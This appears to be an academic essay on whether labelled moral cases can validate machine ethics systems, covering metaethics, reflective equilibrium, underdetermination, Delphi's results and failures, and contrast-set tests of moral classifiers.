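If a common prejudice instead leaves each of them only a 30 per cent chance of being right about this kind of case, the same unanimous verdict has a probability of about 0.014 of being right, although the labels are identical. We can check a thermometer in boiling water, but to check annotators we need other moral judgements that we already trust. Opinions can be evidence, so the second premise is too strong as it stands, but the labels alone don't show how good that evidence is.

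Majority labels can also be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent, as Snoswell and colleagues point out. Suppose three people agree that keeping the weapon is permissible if and only if returning it is dangerous and the danger outweighs the promise.

| | Returning it is dangerous | The danger outweighs the promise | Keeping it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
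| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion. These three majority labels cannot all be correct, whatever makes a moral label correct. The builders would label the case one way if they took a vote on the conditions and derived the conclusion, and the opposite way if they took a vote on the conclusion alone.

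### What dilemmas are for

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that testing a machine on dilemmas is a category mistake. He says a thought experiment supports only a conditional conclusion: if your intuitions are roughly such and such, then this explains them. The trolley problem was a way of thinking about abortion, useful because people have fewer settled opinions about trolleys. LaCroix holds that when two people's intuitions differ, neither is mistaken, because a dilemma has no right answer "by design".

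The paper that introduced the problem, Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), does not quite fit this description. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought we should say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the framing. She treated both verdicts as clear and asked why they differ, when each choice exchanges one life for five.

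One candidate was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend as either an end or a means. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped. Foot had once found this convincing but came to prefer another explanation. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and in general we have a stricter duty not to injure people than to help them. Foot used labelled cases much as Anderson and Anderson later did, holding the verdicts fixed and looking for a principle that would yield both.

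Later versions of the problem are harder. Judith Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning he looks more like the judge than the driver. In a 2009 survey, 68.2 per cent of 931 respondents favoured throwing the switch, 7.6 per cent opposed it and 24.2 per cent gave some other answer (Skeptic Ink, *biggest ever survey of philosophers results*, 2013). Thomson herself changed her mind, arguing in 2008 that we had been wrong to think it permissible to turn the trolley (Shaver, *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, 2011).

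So the switch is a poor test item, and a label that relied on Thomson's judgement would have needed changing in 2008. But Thomson's reversal is also evidence against the claim that the case has no answer, since she regarded her earlier verdict as an error. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that if philosophers had established utilitarianism as the correct theory, we could use dilemmas to validate machines. If so, the obstacle is the lack of a settled theory, not the purpose for which the dilemma was invented. The third premise also doesn't apply to easy cases such as Plato's borrowed weapon, which was never meant to be difficult.

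### What a label would be

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what kind of claim a moral label expresses, which is a question in metaethics. In situation A, for example, which is labelled "wrong", the borrower keeps the weapon although nobody is in danger and the owner has not agreed to a delay.

For a realist, a label makes a claim about a moral fact and is correct if that claim is true. A correct answer key is then possible, although we might never be certain that we have it. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 62 per cent of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. A survey can't settle whether realism is true, just as a vote can't settle whether an act is wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that builders are not entitled to assume realism, though they don't claim it is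 false. They add that even under realism, a benchmark would fail because the world contains endless rare situations that no dataset covers. That objection is about coverage, and the labels in an incomplete dataset can still be correct.

A relativist thinks a label is correct or incorrect only by the standards of some moral code, such as a particular society's. On this view, the builders can have an answer key if they say whose code it follows. A majority vote could still produce a wrong label, since people sometimes misunderstand or misapply the rules of their own society.

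Expressivists hold that "wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that under emotivism, an early version of this view, a benchmark could measure only agreement with people's attitudes. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, have tried to explain how we can still call moral claims true. Roughly, to say that the label on A is correct is to join in disapproving of what the borrower does. On this account, builders can mark answers as mistaken, but doing so takes a moral stand, as does calling a person cruel or honest.

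According to constructivists, moral claims are true if they would result from a suitable procedure, such as an agreement between free and equal people under fair conditions. The label on A could then be correct even if most people rejected it, because the procedure's result need not match anyone's present opinion. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if realism is false, there is no ground truth about ethics. Their list of alternatives to realism leaves out constructivism, which is the strongest challenge to this argument. Constructivists deny that moral facts exist independently of us, but still hold that moral questions have right and wrong answers.

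The argument succeeds completely only under error theory, the view that all moral claims are false because nothing has the properties they ascribe to it. On this view, the label "wrong" on A is false. If "permissible" is also a moral claim, that label is false too, and no possible answer key is right.

LaCroix and Luccioni have therefore not shown that an ethics benchmark is impossible. They make a better case for the narrower claim that a score means little until somebody says what standard the labels represent. LaCroix grants that an anti-realist may reasonably use survey data to measure social acceptability, and objects only when researchers present the result as a measure of ethics. The practical danger is that a company whose car matches the survey will advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's. In their 2022 draft, LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers instead report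 that a model aligns with a named set of values in a named context. That would be more honest, though they recognise that it would not settle which values a model ought to have.

### Cases on which moral outlooks agree

One reply to the argument is that some verdicts can be accepted without first settling on a theory. Realists and expressivists disagree about what makes it wrong to torture someone for fun, but they agree that it is wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves note that rival moral theories often recommend the same action for different reasons. Some datasets are designed with this in mind. MoralChoice started from ten rules of common morality drawn up by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Shaw and colleagues took cases from it and separated the clear ones from the ambiguous ones.

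Snoswell and colleagues accept that there may be a ground truth in extreme cases, but they think reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They would rather ask whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range. The builders would then replace the single label y with a set Y of acceptable labels, and a program would pass if f(x) belongs to Y. The set might be {wrong} in situation A and {wrong, permissible} in situation C, where every answer would pass and the case would no longer test the verdict.

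Accepting a range of verdicts avoids inventing right answers to disputed questions. Someone still has to make a moral judgement about where that range ends, though it is often an easier one.

### Revising the borrowed weapon

Another reply is that labels can be provisional. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that we work back and forth between our principles and our judgements about cases, changing whichever seems less secure until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the process begins with considered judgements, which exclude those made in haste, under duress or out of self-interest. The wide version also includes background theories, such as theories of human psychology, whose support should be largely independent of the moral judgements in question. People can revise any of these judgements,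 principles or theories, and the equilibrium is never final.

Suppose the builders of the weapon set begin with the principle that keeping the weapon is wrong whenever the owner asks for it. The verdict on situation B, in which returning the weapon would endanger someone, contradicts this principle. That verdict is firm, so they add an exception for danger. In situation C, the owner agreed to a delay but now wants the weapon back. The revised principle implies that keeping it is wrong, but the label is "permissible".

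They could add a second exception, but they were never sure about C, and when they think about favours in general, they find that a person who grants one can usually withdraw it. So this time they keep the principle and change the label on C to "wrong". They may have to reconsider if they later come across a case in which the borrower paid for the delay.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces attempts to formalise this process to a 2021 model by Claus Beisbart that combined logic with optimisation. In a toy version, each exception in the principle adds a penalty of 2 points, revising the firm verdict on B adds 5, and revising the shaky verdict on C adds 1.

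| Keeping the weapon is wrong if the owner asks for it | Verdicts to revise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| without exception | B and C | 0 + 5 + 1 = 6 |
| unless returning it would endanger someone | C | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| unless returning it would endanger someone or the owner agreed to a delay | none | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The middle principle has the lowest total penalty. If the builders had felt surer about C and set the penalty for revising it at 3, the middle principle's total would have been 5 and the last principle would have had the lowest. The arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit, but the builders still have to decide how firmly they hold each verdict.

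The revision also changes the test scores. The simple learner trained on A and B answered "wrong" for C, so its test accuracy rises from zero out of one to one out of one, although the program has not changed. Under the revised principle, keeping the weapon is wrong in four of the sixteen situations instead of two, so the accuracy of a program that always answers "permissible" falls from 87.5 to 75 per cent.

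The builders did the reflecting here. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, counts a system as capable of moral reflection only if it can examine its own moral framework and revise it when it finds inconsistencies. By that standard, a program that only adjusts to the new label on C has not reflected.

The usual objection to reflective equilibrium is that a set of beliefs can be coherent but mistaken. If the builders start with bad judgements and hold them firmly enough, the principle easiest to reconcile with them will be a bad one.

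### Lists that flag failures

A list of cases can also have a more limited use, which does not require measuring how ethical a system is. *Reading the ethicists*, a forum review of machine-ethics articles, discusses Vivek Nallur's proposal to compare systems on a shared set of dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. The reviewer thinks this will not work, mainly because a medical adviser and a self-driving car need different solutions, so comparing their scores would be of little use. The reviewer suggests using a long list of ethical questions instead. The designers of an important system would pick out the questions they can translate into its terms and check that it gives acceptable answers. For example, a car's designers could turn "Is it better to kill one person or two?" into a set of road scenarios and skip the questions about medicine.

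Such a check can show that a car is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable. If every acceptable car would hit one person rather than two, other things being equal, then a car that would hit two is unacceptable. A car that gives the right answer may still be unacceptable for other reasons. The designers therefore need correct labels only for the questions they use, and they can choose the clearest ones. They don't need a representative sample of moral cases or a complete moral theory, but they do need to translate each question well, because a car could pass a badly translated question and still fail on the road.

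### The runaway slave

All three replies depend on our ability to recognise clear cases, and people have been confidently wrong about cases that seemed clear to them. Suppose a labelled set compiled in Plato's Athens included a case in which a man shelters a runaway slave and refuses to return him to his owner. Most free Athenians would probably have labelled the refusal "wrong", though hardly anyone would today.

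The label is still an accurate record of Athenian opinion, and a model that reproduced it would align well with the values of free Athenians. We need something more than their opinion to say that they were mistaken. A realist or a constructivist can appeal to a standard that the Athenians failed to meet, and an expressivist can condemn slavery wherever it occurs. A relativist can say that the label is wrong by our code but has to add that it may have been right by theirs, which many people see as a reason to reject relativism.

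Filtering for agreement would not have caught the error. The label might have passed with 95 per cent of the vote, because free citizens shared an upbringing and a stake in slavery, just as the five annotators shared a prejudice. It would have been much less likely to pass if the builders had also asked the slaves. Agreement is better evidence when it includes the people the verdict harms and comes from people whose outlooks developed separately. Even then, it makes a shared mistake less likely but does not rule one out.

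People can use reflective equilibrium to find the mistake, but they can also fail to find it. Excluding self-interested judgements would remove those of the slave owners. Athenians also had a law against enslaving citizens for debt, so someone could have asked what difference between a citizen and a slave justified treating them so differently. Aristotle's answer was that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the capacity to deliberate. For people who accept this background theory, the label is consistent with their other beliefs, but it stops being consistent once they test the theory against independent evidence about what slaves can do.

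The revised weapon principle would not have helped either. Under that principle, keeping what the owner asks for is wrong unless returning it would endanger someone. An Athenian who did not think of the slave as "someone" would have entered "no" for danger, however severe a beating the slave faced, and the principle would have labelled keeping him "wrong". The error was in the description of the case, which treated a man as borrowed property.

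In a list of failure checks, the label would have done harm, because a program would have failed for sheltering the runaway and passed for handing him over. Designers who re-examined both the program and the label after a failure might still have noticed the problem. But if their rule was to correct every failure before release, they would have trained the program to send him back.

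## What a finite set of cases implies about a new one

Even if the builders get every label right, including the one on the runaway slave, their program still has to judge situations that nobody has labelled. The labelled cases may imply very little about those.

### Counting the rules that fit

The borrowed-weapon table has four yes/no facts (the promise, the request, the danger and the agreed delay), which give 16 possible situations. A verdict rule labels keeping the weapon "wrong" or "permissible" in each situation, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Most are implausible, but each remains a candidate until it conflicts with a labelled case.

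Every new label excludes half of the remaining rules. Suppose the builders label only the eight situations in which nobody is endangered. They follow the principle they reached by reflection and mark keeping the weapon as wrong in the four where the owner asks for it and permissible in the other four. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 rules, which agree on the eight safe situations and differ on the eight dangerous ones. In situation B, which is Plato's case with a promise added, half of these rules make keeping the weapon permissible and half make it wrong. One of the 256 makes it wrong in every dangerous situation, so a program that followed this rule would hand the weapon back in all eight.

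This is underdetermination, which means that several incompatible rules fit all the labelled cases. Adding annotators does not help, because even if a thousand more people confirmed the eight verdicts, 256 rules would still fit them.

Choosing the simplest rule that fits the eight labels does not produce the rule the builders want. The simplest rule is "keeping the weapon is wrong if the owner asks for it", which ignores danger. The builders' rule adds "unless returning it would endanger someone", which makes it longer without fitting the labels any better. The simple learner with four weights also ignores danger. Danger holds in none of the eight cases, so the weight on danger stays at zero, and the program treats a madman's request like anyone else's.

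### What a random sample can guarantee

Learning theory offers a guarantee if the builders draw their cases at random. Let H be the set of rules under consideration, |H| the number of rules in it, and m the number of labelled cases. The standard bound is

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If m is at least this large and H contains the rule behind the labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m cases will mislabel at most a fraction ε of new cases.

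A rule that errs on more than a share ε of cases has a probability below (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random cases, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m cases is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

For the weapon table, with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (11.09 + 3.00) ≈ 281.7, or 282 random draws. The table has only 16 rows, which the builders could label completely in an afternoon. With ten facts, there would be 1,024 situations and the bound would be 14,256 draws. As long as every possible rule is allowed, this bound exceeds the number of situations. Builders save effort only if they can rule out most rules before they look at any cases.

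The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The eight safe situations were not a random sample of loans, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Even where it applies, it limits how often the program errs but not how serious the errors are. If one loan in a thousand involves danger, a random sample of 282 loans has about a 75 per cent chance of containing no dangerous case. A program that learns from such a sample to ignore danger will give a weapon to any madman who asks for one, yet it will be wrong about no more than one new loan in a thousand, well within the 5 per cent allowed.

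### Features that change sides

A natural way to eliminate rules in advance is to assume that each fact can push the verdict in only one direction. A promise or a request can then push it only towards "wrong", and danger or an agreed delay only towards "permissible". Only 168 of the 65,536 rules meet this condition. The eight safe labels reduce them to six, and one more label, "permissible" for situation B, leaves a single rule, because if danger justifies keeping the weapon despite a promise, a request and no agreed delay, it also justifies keeping it when there is less reason to return it. Nine labels therefore fix all sixteen verdicts, whereas without the assumption they would leave 128 rules. MedEthEx relied on the same kind of assumption, since its conditions were all lower limits.

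Jonathan Dancy, the particularist whose remarks on neural networks prompted Guarini's experiments, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but when little Joe squashes worms for fun, his enjoyment is a reason against it. Causing pain is usually a reason against an act, but if right actions pain Satan, that is no reason to avoid them. Having borrowed a book from you is usually a reason to return it, but not if you stole it from the library. The book example closely resembles the colleague's objection about the stolen weapon, where the "owner's" request carries no weight.

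The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* warns that particularism and its rival, generalism, are each traditions that include several views. If, as Dancy claims, a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, any of the 65,536 rules could be the right one, however irregular. Builders therefore can't count on getting all sixteen verdicts from nine labels, though Dancy's claim doesn't imply that verdicts are random.

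Particularism is also awkward for anyone who builds a sandbox. Jackson (2016) explains in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* that, on a particularist view, a feature's importance in an imaginary case does not show that it has the same importance in a real one. Jackson thinks particularists can still learn from imaginary cases, and uses John Dewey's account of imagination to explain how.

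Generalists reply that such examples only show that somebody stated the principle badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they might replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Similarly, "return what you borrowed" could become "return what you borrowed to a person who is entitled to it". A person's entitlement to the thing seems to count in favour of returning it in every case, and the builders made the same change when they added a column for rightful ownership.

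This works if the exceptions are few and people can state them without making a further moral judgement. Promises are a hard test because a promise may not bind if it was made under threat or ought not to have been made. In a note to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini describes a man called Habib who promises to take Jasmine to a parade. His promise is acceptable because he is her father, but a stranger should not make the same promise without consulting her parents. Which promises are acceptable depends on family, professional and other relationships, and Guarini doubts that a principle short enough to reason with could cover all this in non-moral terms. "Keep your promises, except those you ought not to have made" is good advice for a person, but a program can follow it only if it can already tell which promises people ought not to make.

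Critics of particularism argue that because people learn moral concepts from instances, those instances must resemble one another in ways that only a generalist can accept. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replies that this does not follow. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, grants that sensitive people who attend to the details often make the best decisions, but doubts that particularists can give an adequate account of moral education.

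Guarini's networks sorted cases without a principle, as Dancy had suggested networks might, but Guarini thought they raised doubts about Dancy's view. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he starts from the way people judge one case to be more like a second than like a third. Such judgements seem to require dimensions along which cases can be alike. Guarini regards principles about single features, such as "killing a person counts against an act", as attempts to put those dimensions into words. On this account, the victim's innocence may make a killing worse without changing whether killing counts for or against an act. When he later examined how a trained network had arranged its cases, he found it hard to explain the arrangement without assuming that single features make their own contribution.

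That finding may reflect the labels more than morality. If a feature always counts the same way in the labels, as saving lives and making money each seem to in Guarini's first set of cases, a network trained on those labels is likely to represent the feature that way too. A better test of Dancy's view would include cases like Joe and the worms.

### Early warnings about learning values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe the same problem for very powerful AI, where the stakes are higher. They argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Learning from examples does not remove the difficulty, because a machine may pick up a pattern that the examples share only by coincidence. A powerful machine would also change the world, and a principle that worked in familiar circumstances might fail in the new ones. In terms of the learning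 bound, its actions would change the source of new cases. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend starting from ideal preference theories, which roughly concern what people would want if they were better informed.

The usual illustration of a coincidental pattern is a story about tanks. A program learns to distinguish photographs of woods that conceal a tank from photographs of empty woods. It does extremely well on photographs held back from training, but poorly on new ones. The photographers had taken the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and those of tanks on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to detect brightness. The story may be apocryphal, and Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, calls it a parable.

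In this story, brightness is a shortcut, a feature that predicts a dataset's labels but does not make them right. Testing on held-out photographs did not reveal the shortcut because they were taken on the same two days as the training photographs.

Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, applies the point to values. In his example, a training set gives high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. The simplest pattern in it may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable. A machine that acted on this pattern might build mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. The builders could prevent this by including such dolls with a low rating, but they might not think to do so because it is so obvious to people that the dolls do not matter.

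Soares therefore wants a machine that detects when its examples give no information about something that might matter, and asks about it. This is easy in the weapon table, where the danger column is "no" in all eight labelled rows, so a program could ask what happens when it is "yes". But real situations aren't already divided into columns, and the examples in any set have countless features in common. Soares imagines a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and that asks whether the human-shaped things need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

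A machine may also come to describe the world in new terms. Soares gives the example of a machine trained to produce diamond, with labels that depend on how carbon atoms are bonded. If the machine then adopts a more detailed physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, its picture of the world may no longer contain anything that counts as a carbon atom, so the labels will not apply to anything in it. A good learner would work out that the builders meant a nucleus with six protons, but Soares knew of no reliable method for this.

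He saw a possible way to avoid the problem of endless questions. A system with a good enough model of people might already have enough information to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. The designers would still have to make it use that information correctly.

### What a language model already expects

Language models have a lot of such information. The text they learn from includes many stories in which giving a weapon to an enraged person ends badly, and few in which a borrower's duty depends on the wind. A language model trained on the eight safe situations would therefore not treat the 256 remaining rules as equally likely. This is a good reply to the counting argument, which assumes that a learner begins with no expectations.

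But if the reply is right, the labels deserve less of the credit. Under one rule, keeping the weapon is wrong if the owner asks for it. A second rule adds an exception for danger. If a model trained on human text starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the second rule, training on the eight labels leaves those odds unchanged, because both rules fit all eight. The model will probably keep the weapon from the madman, but everything it has learned about danger came from the text. For the same reason, training on the labelled cases does not change a prejudice learned from the text if the cases have no bearing on it.

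### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a large-scale test of this approach online. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the program, Delphi, which gives a short moral verdict on almost any situation a user types in. It was built on a language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that had received further training on common-sense questions.

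The researchers then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, most of them from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. They assembled the bank from four existing datasets, including ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, which supplied about 1.5 million of the judgements. The bank covers fewer than 1.7 million separate situations, because the researchers also turned statements into questions, reversed judgements to create false ones, and varied the punctuation and grammar.

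*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, reports that crowdworkers judged 1,000 of Delphi's answers to held-out queries and accepted 92.8 per cent of them. Without examples in their prompts, GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent. With examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8 per cent.

Another Delphi result supports the reply about prior expectations. When trained on only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi matched 86.9 per cent of the held-out labels. Training on the full set raised this to 93.2 per cent. Most of what Delphi needed to predict these labels must therefore have been in the model before this training.

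Delphi could also adjust to context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations like these by adding details to simple acts. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

The public then sent Delphi more than four million queries. Visitors soon found verdicts that were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi also labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Within days, the website added a disclaimer, followed by terms and conditions with three boxes to tick. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* found that Delphi labelled "becoming a robot"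 bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. The researchers also reported that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

The program could score 92.8 per cent and still approve of genocide because the score came from queries by crowdworkers, who write about roommates, phone calls and funerals, while the genocide query came from website visitors trying to provoke mistakes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good" were under-represented in the training data.

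Researchers also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi should have agreed with all of them, but it rejected 1.3 per cent overall and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have read some of the original statements as claims about how the world treats poor people, rather than about the rights they should have. The training examples had not determined which reading to use.

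The team tried two repairs. They first added cases from the new source, collecting new judgements on 78,131 queries from the website and retraining the model, which cut the 1.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi's verdicts on a query, its parts and its paraphrases with verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and searches for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. The hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on hostile queries from the website but lowered it by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank.

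### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the task itself is flawed, so better answers would not solve the problem. Part of their argument is that a model like Delphi can be good only if its training situations represent all the situations that call for moral judgement, and it is unclear how anyone could determine what a representative sample would look like. There is no list of such situations to sample from, as a pollster might sample from a list of voters. Even a model that met this condition would only approximate the result of polling the same population at the same time.

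They also point out that the training data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking it if you're pregnant. This makes underdetermination worse, because if health risks, breaches of religious rules and moral wrongs all receive the same label, the cases do not determine which kind of badness the program should detect in a new one.

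Talat and colleagues also object on grounds other than generalisation. Averaging many guesses can give a good estimate of an ox's weight, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but they deny that moral questions have such an answer. They argue that a program that replies "It's wrong" is making moral judgements, even if its builders describe it as a record of what people think. People also can't argue with Delphi or hold it responsible, as they can with a crowdworker. Talat and colleagues call such models "unsafe at any accuracy" and would prefer to make machines safe without giving them any capacity for moral judgement, much as seat belts make cars safer.

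In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts particular people's judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. They say it is certainly not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. They present it as a first step towards Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Cases would supply the detail and general rules would remove shared prejudices, as in the hybrid.

The defence that Delphi only describes people's moral views answers the charge that it claims to know the moral truth. It doesn't excuse Delphi's errors about genocide, which are wrong even as descriptions, because hardly any American crowdworker would approve of genocide that creates jobs. The sampling objection, though, is weaker than Talat and colleagues suggest. Nobody can show that a sample of English sentences is representative either, yet language models handle most new sentences. Without a guarantee that the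 sample is representative, the only way to find out how a program handles unfamiliar cases is to test it on some.

### Changing three to five words

A contrast set is one way to test whether a program relies on a shortcut. Each edited case looks almost the same as the original but has a different correct answer, so a program that relies on a shortcut will tend to repeat its old answer and get the new case wrong.

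Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made contrast sets from Moral Stories, one of the four datasets in the Norm Bank. Crowdworkers wrote each story by starting from a social norm, such as that one should not pressure people to start smoking, and describing a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral way to act on it, and the consequences of each. The dataset's creators trained a classifier that labelled actions as moral or immoral with 99.8 per cent accuracy when it also had the norm, the situation and the consequences, but 84 per cent when it had only the action. Some of the difference may come from a shortcut, since a final sentence in which somebody gets hurt strongly suggests that the action was immoral.

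Fitzgerald tested a replica of this classifier, which scored 99.55 per cent on the original test cases. He then edited stories from the first 333 rows of the dataset in several ways.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Cases | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders swapped | no | 324 | 100.0 |
| Irrelevant or misleading norm attached | no | 333 | 98.2 |
| Text wrongly states that the act is moral or immoral | no | 227 | 77.1 |
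| Wording hints at the wrong verdict | no | 101 | 59.4 |
| Facts changed, often by three to five words | yes | 188 | 51.6 |
| Only the object of the action changed (part of the previous row) | yes | 23 | 26.1 |

In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald changed to candy cigarettes. In another, he changed "gaining weight" to "losing weight". The classifier missed about half of all such changes and 17 of the 23 changes of object.

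The score of 51.6 per cent probably doesn't reflect guessing, even though there are only two verdicts. A classifier that ignored the edits would have repeated its original answers and scored close to zero, because the edits reversed every correct verdict. This classifier changed its verdict in about half of the cases, so it was using some of the relevant facts, though far fewer than its 99.55 per cent accuracy on the original test would suggest.

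The effect of the wrong hints is further evidence of a shortcut. A statement that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space should not affect the verdict on the shooting, yet statements like this lowered accuracy by more than 22 percentage points. Some of the indirect hints may have changed the facts as well as the tone. As Fitzgerald recognises, saying that someone threw away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children" implies that the person had a chance to donate them.

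One person wrote both the edits and the new labels behind these results, and no second annotator checked them. Some of the labels are debatable. Many parents would object to candy cigarettes too, for example. The group in which only the object changed has just 23 cases, so its 6 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 10 to 48 per cent.

Delphi's perfect record on the direction of its shifts seems to conflict with Fitzgerald's result. Delphi is a much larger model, and it was trained more on such changes because its data included many acts with and without added context. But its makers also wrote the 259 situations themselves, whereas Fitzgerald was an outsider looking for weaknesses. Visitors to Delphi's website, also outsiders, found errors that the 259 situations had not revealed.

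Fitzgerald's classifier is old and small by current standards, and a language model of 2026 would very probably distinguish a cigarette from a sweet. The closest evidence on newer models is Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, but most of the details they added left open whether the verdict ought to change. A contrast set for current models would need subtler edits than candy cigarettes, and several annotators to confirm that each edit reverses the verdict.

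Builders can use the same idea to choose which cases to label. The sixteen weapon situations contain 32 minimal pairs, which differ in only one fact. Twelve of these pairs are among the eight safe situations, so none of the twelve differs in danger. Situations A and B are one of the eight pairs that do, so a learner gets more information about danger from those two labels than from the labels of all eight safe situations. But builders can only vary the facts they think of, and none of the 32 pairs involves a stolen weapon.

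## Right verdicts and right reasons

A program that gets all 32 weapon pairs right gives verdicts that depend on the relevant facts, but it may still reach them for the wrong reasons. Moral performance means giving acceptable moral answers, whereas moral competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them right.

### Two judges with the same verdicts

Two hypothetical people, Iris and Leon, judge all sixteen borrowed-weapon situations. Iris thinks owners should get their property back unless somebody could get hurt. Leon wants to stay out of court. He expects an owner to sue a borrower who keeps a weapon for no good reason, and the city to prosecute anyone who arms a madman. Both therefore match the builders' revised labels in every situation.

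No test on those sixteen situations can distinguish Iris from Leon, but adding a fifth fact could. If nobody could trace the weapon to the borrower, Leon would lose his reason to keep it from the madman, but Iris would still have hers. Kant made a similar point about a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, and whose customers have nothing to complain about until it stops being so.

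### Why good answers are weak evidence

Julia Haas, who had proposed the moral gridworlds, and ten colleagues argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that existing tests measure performance and cannot establish competence. Some researchers had begun to credit language models with moral expertise, but one of the ten, the philosopher Joshua May, objected in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that nobody yet had a test for it.

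The first difficulty is that a model may reproduce text it was trained on. Language models have learned from most of the public internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. Researchers call a test case contaminated if it was in a model's training text. Holding cases back, as the builders of the weapon program did with situation C, does not prevent contamination if the cases have ever been online. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and gets 70 per cent of unfamiliar cases right. It will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85 per cent, and nobody could tell from the score which answers it had memorised. Deleting exact copies from the training text would still leave paraphrases of the trolley problem and lectures about it. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases that are in no model's training text, written so that a familiar-sounding answer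 is likely to be wrong.

Moral cases also have many interacting dimensions. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent judge has to take the party into account and ignore the day. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply. They recommend systematically varying the relevant and irrelevant details within each case.

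The remaining difficulty is that one model serves people with different moral outlooks. If it tells a Mormon to avoid coffee and tells someone else that coffee is fine, it may be adapting correctly or just agreeing with whoever is asking. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this problem and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

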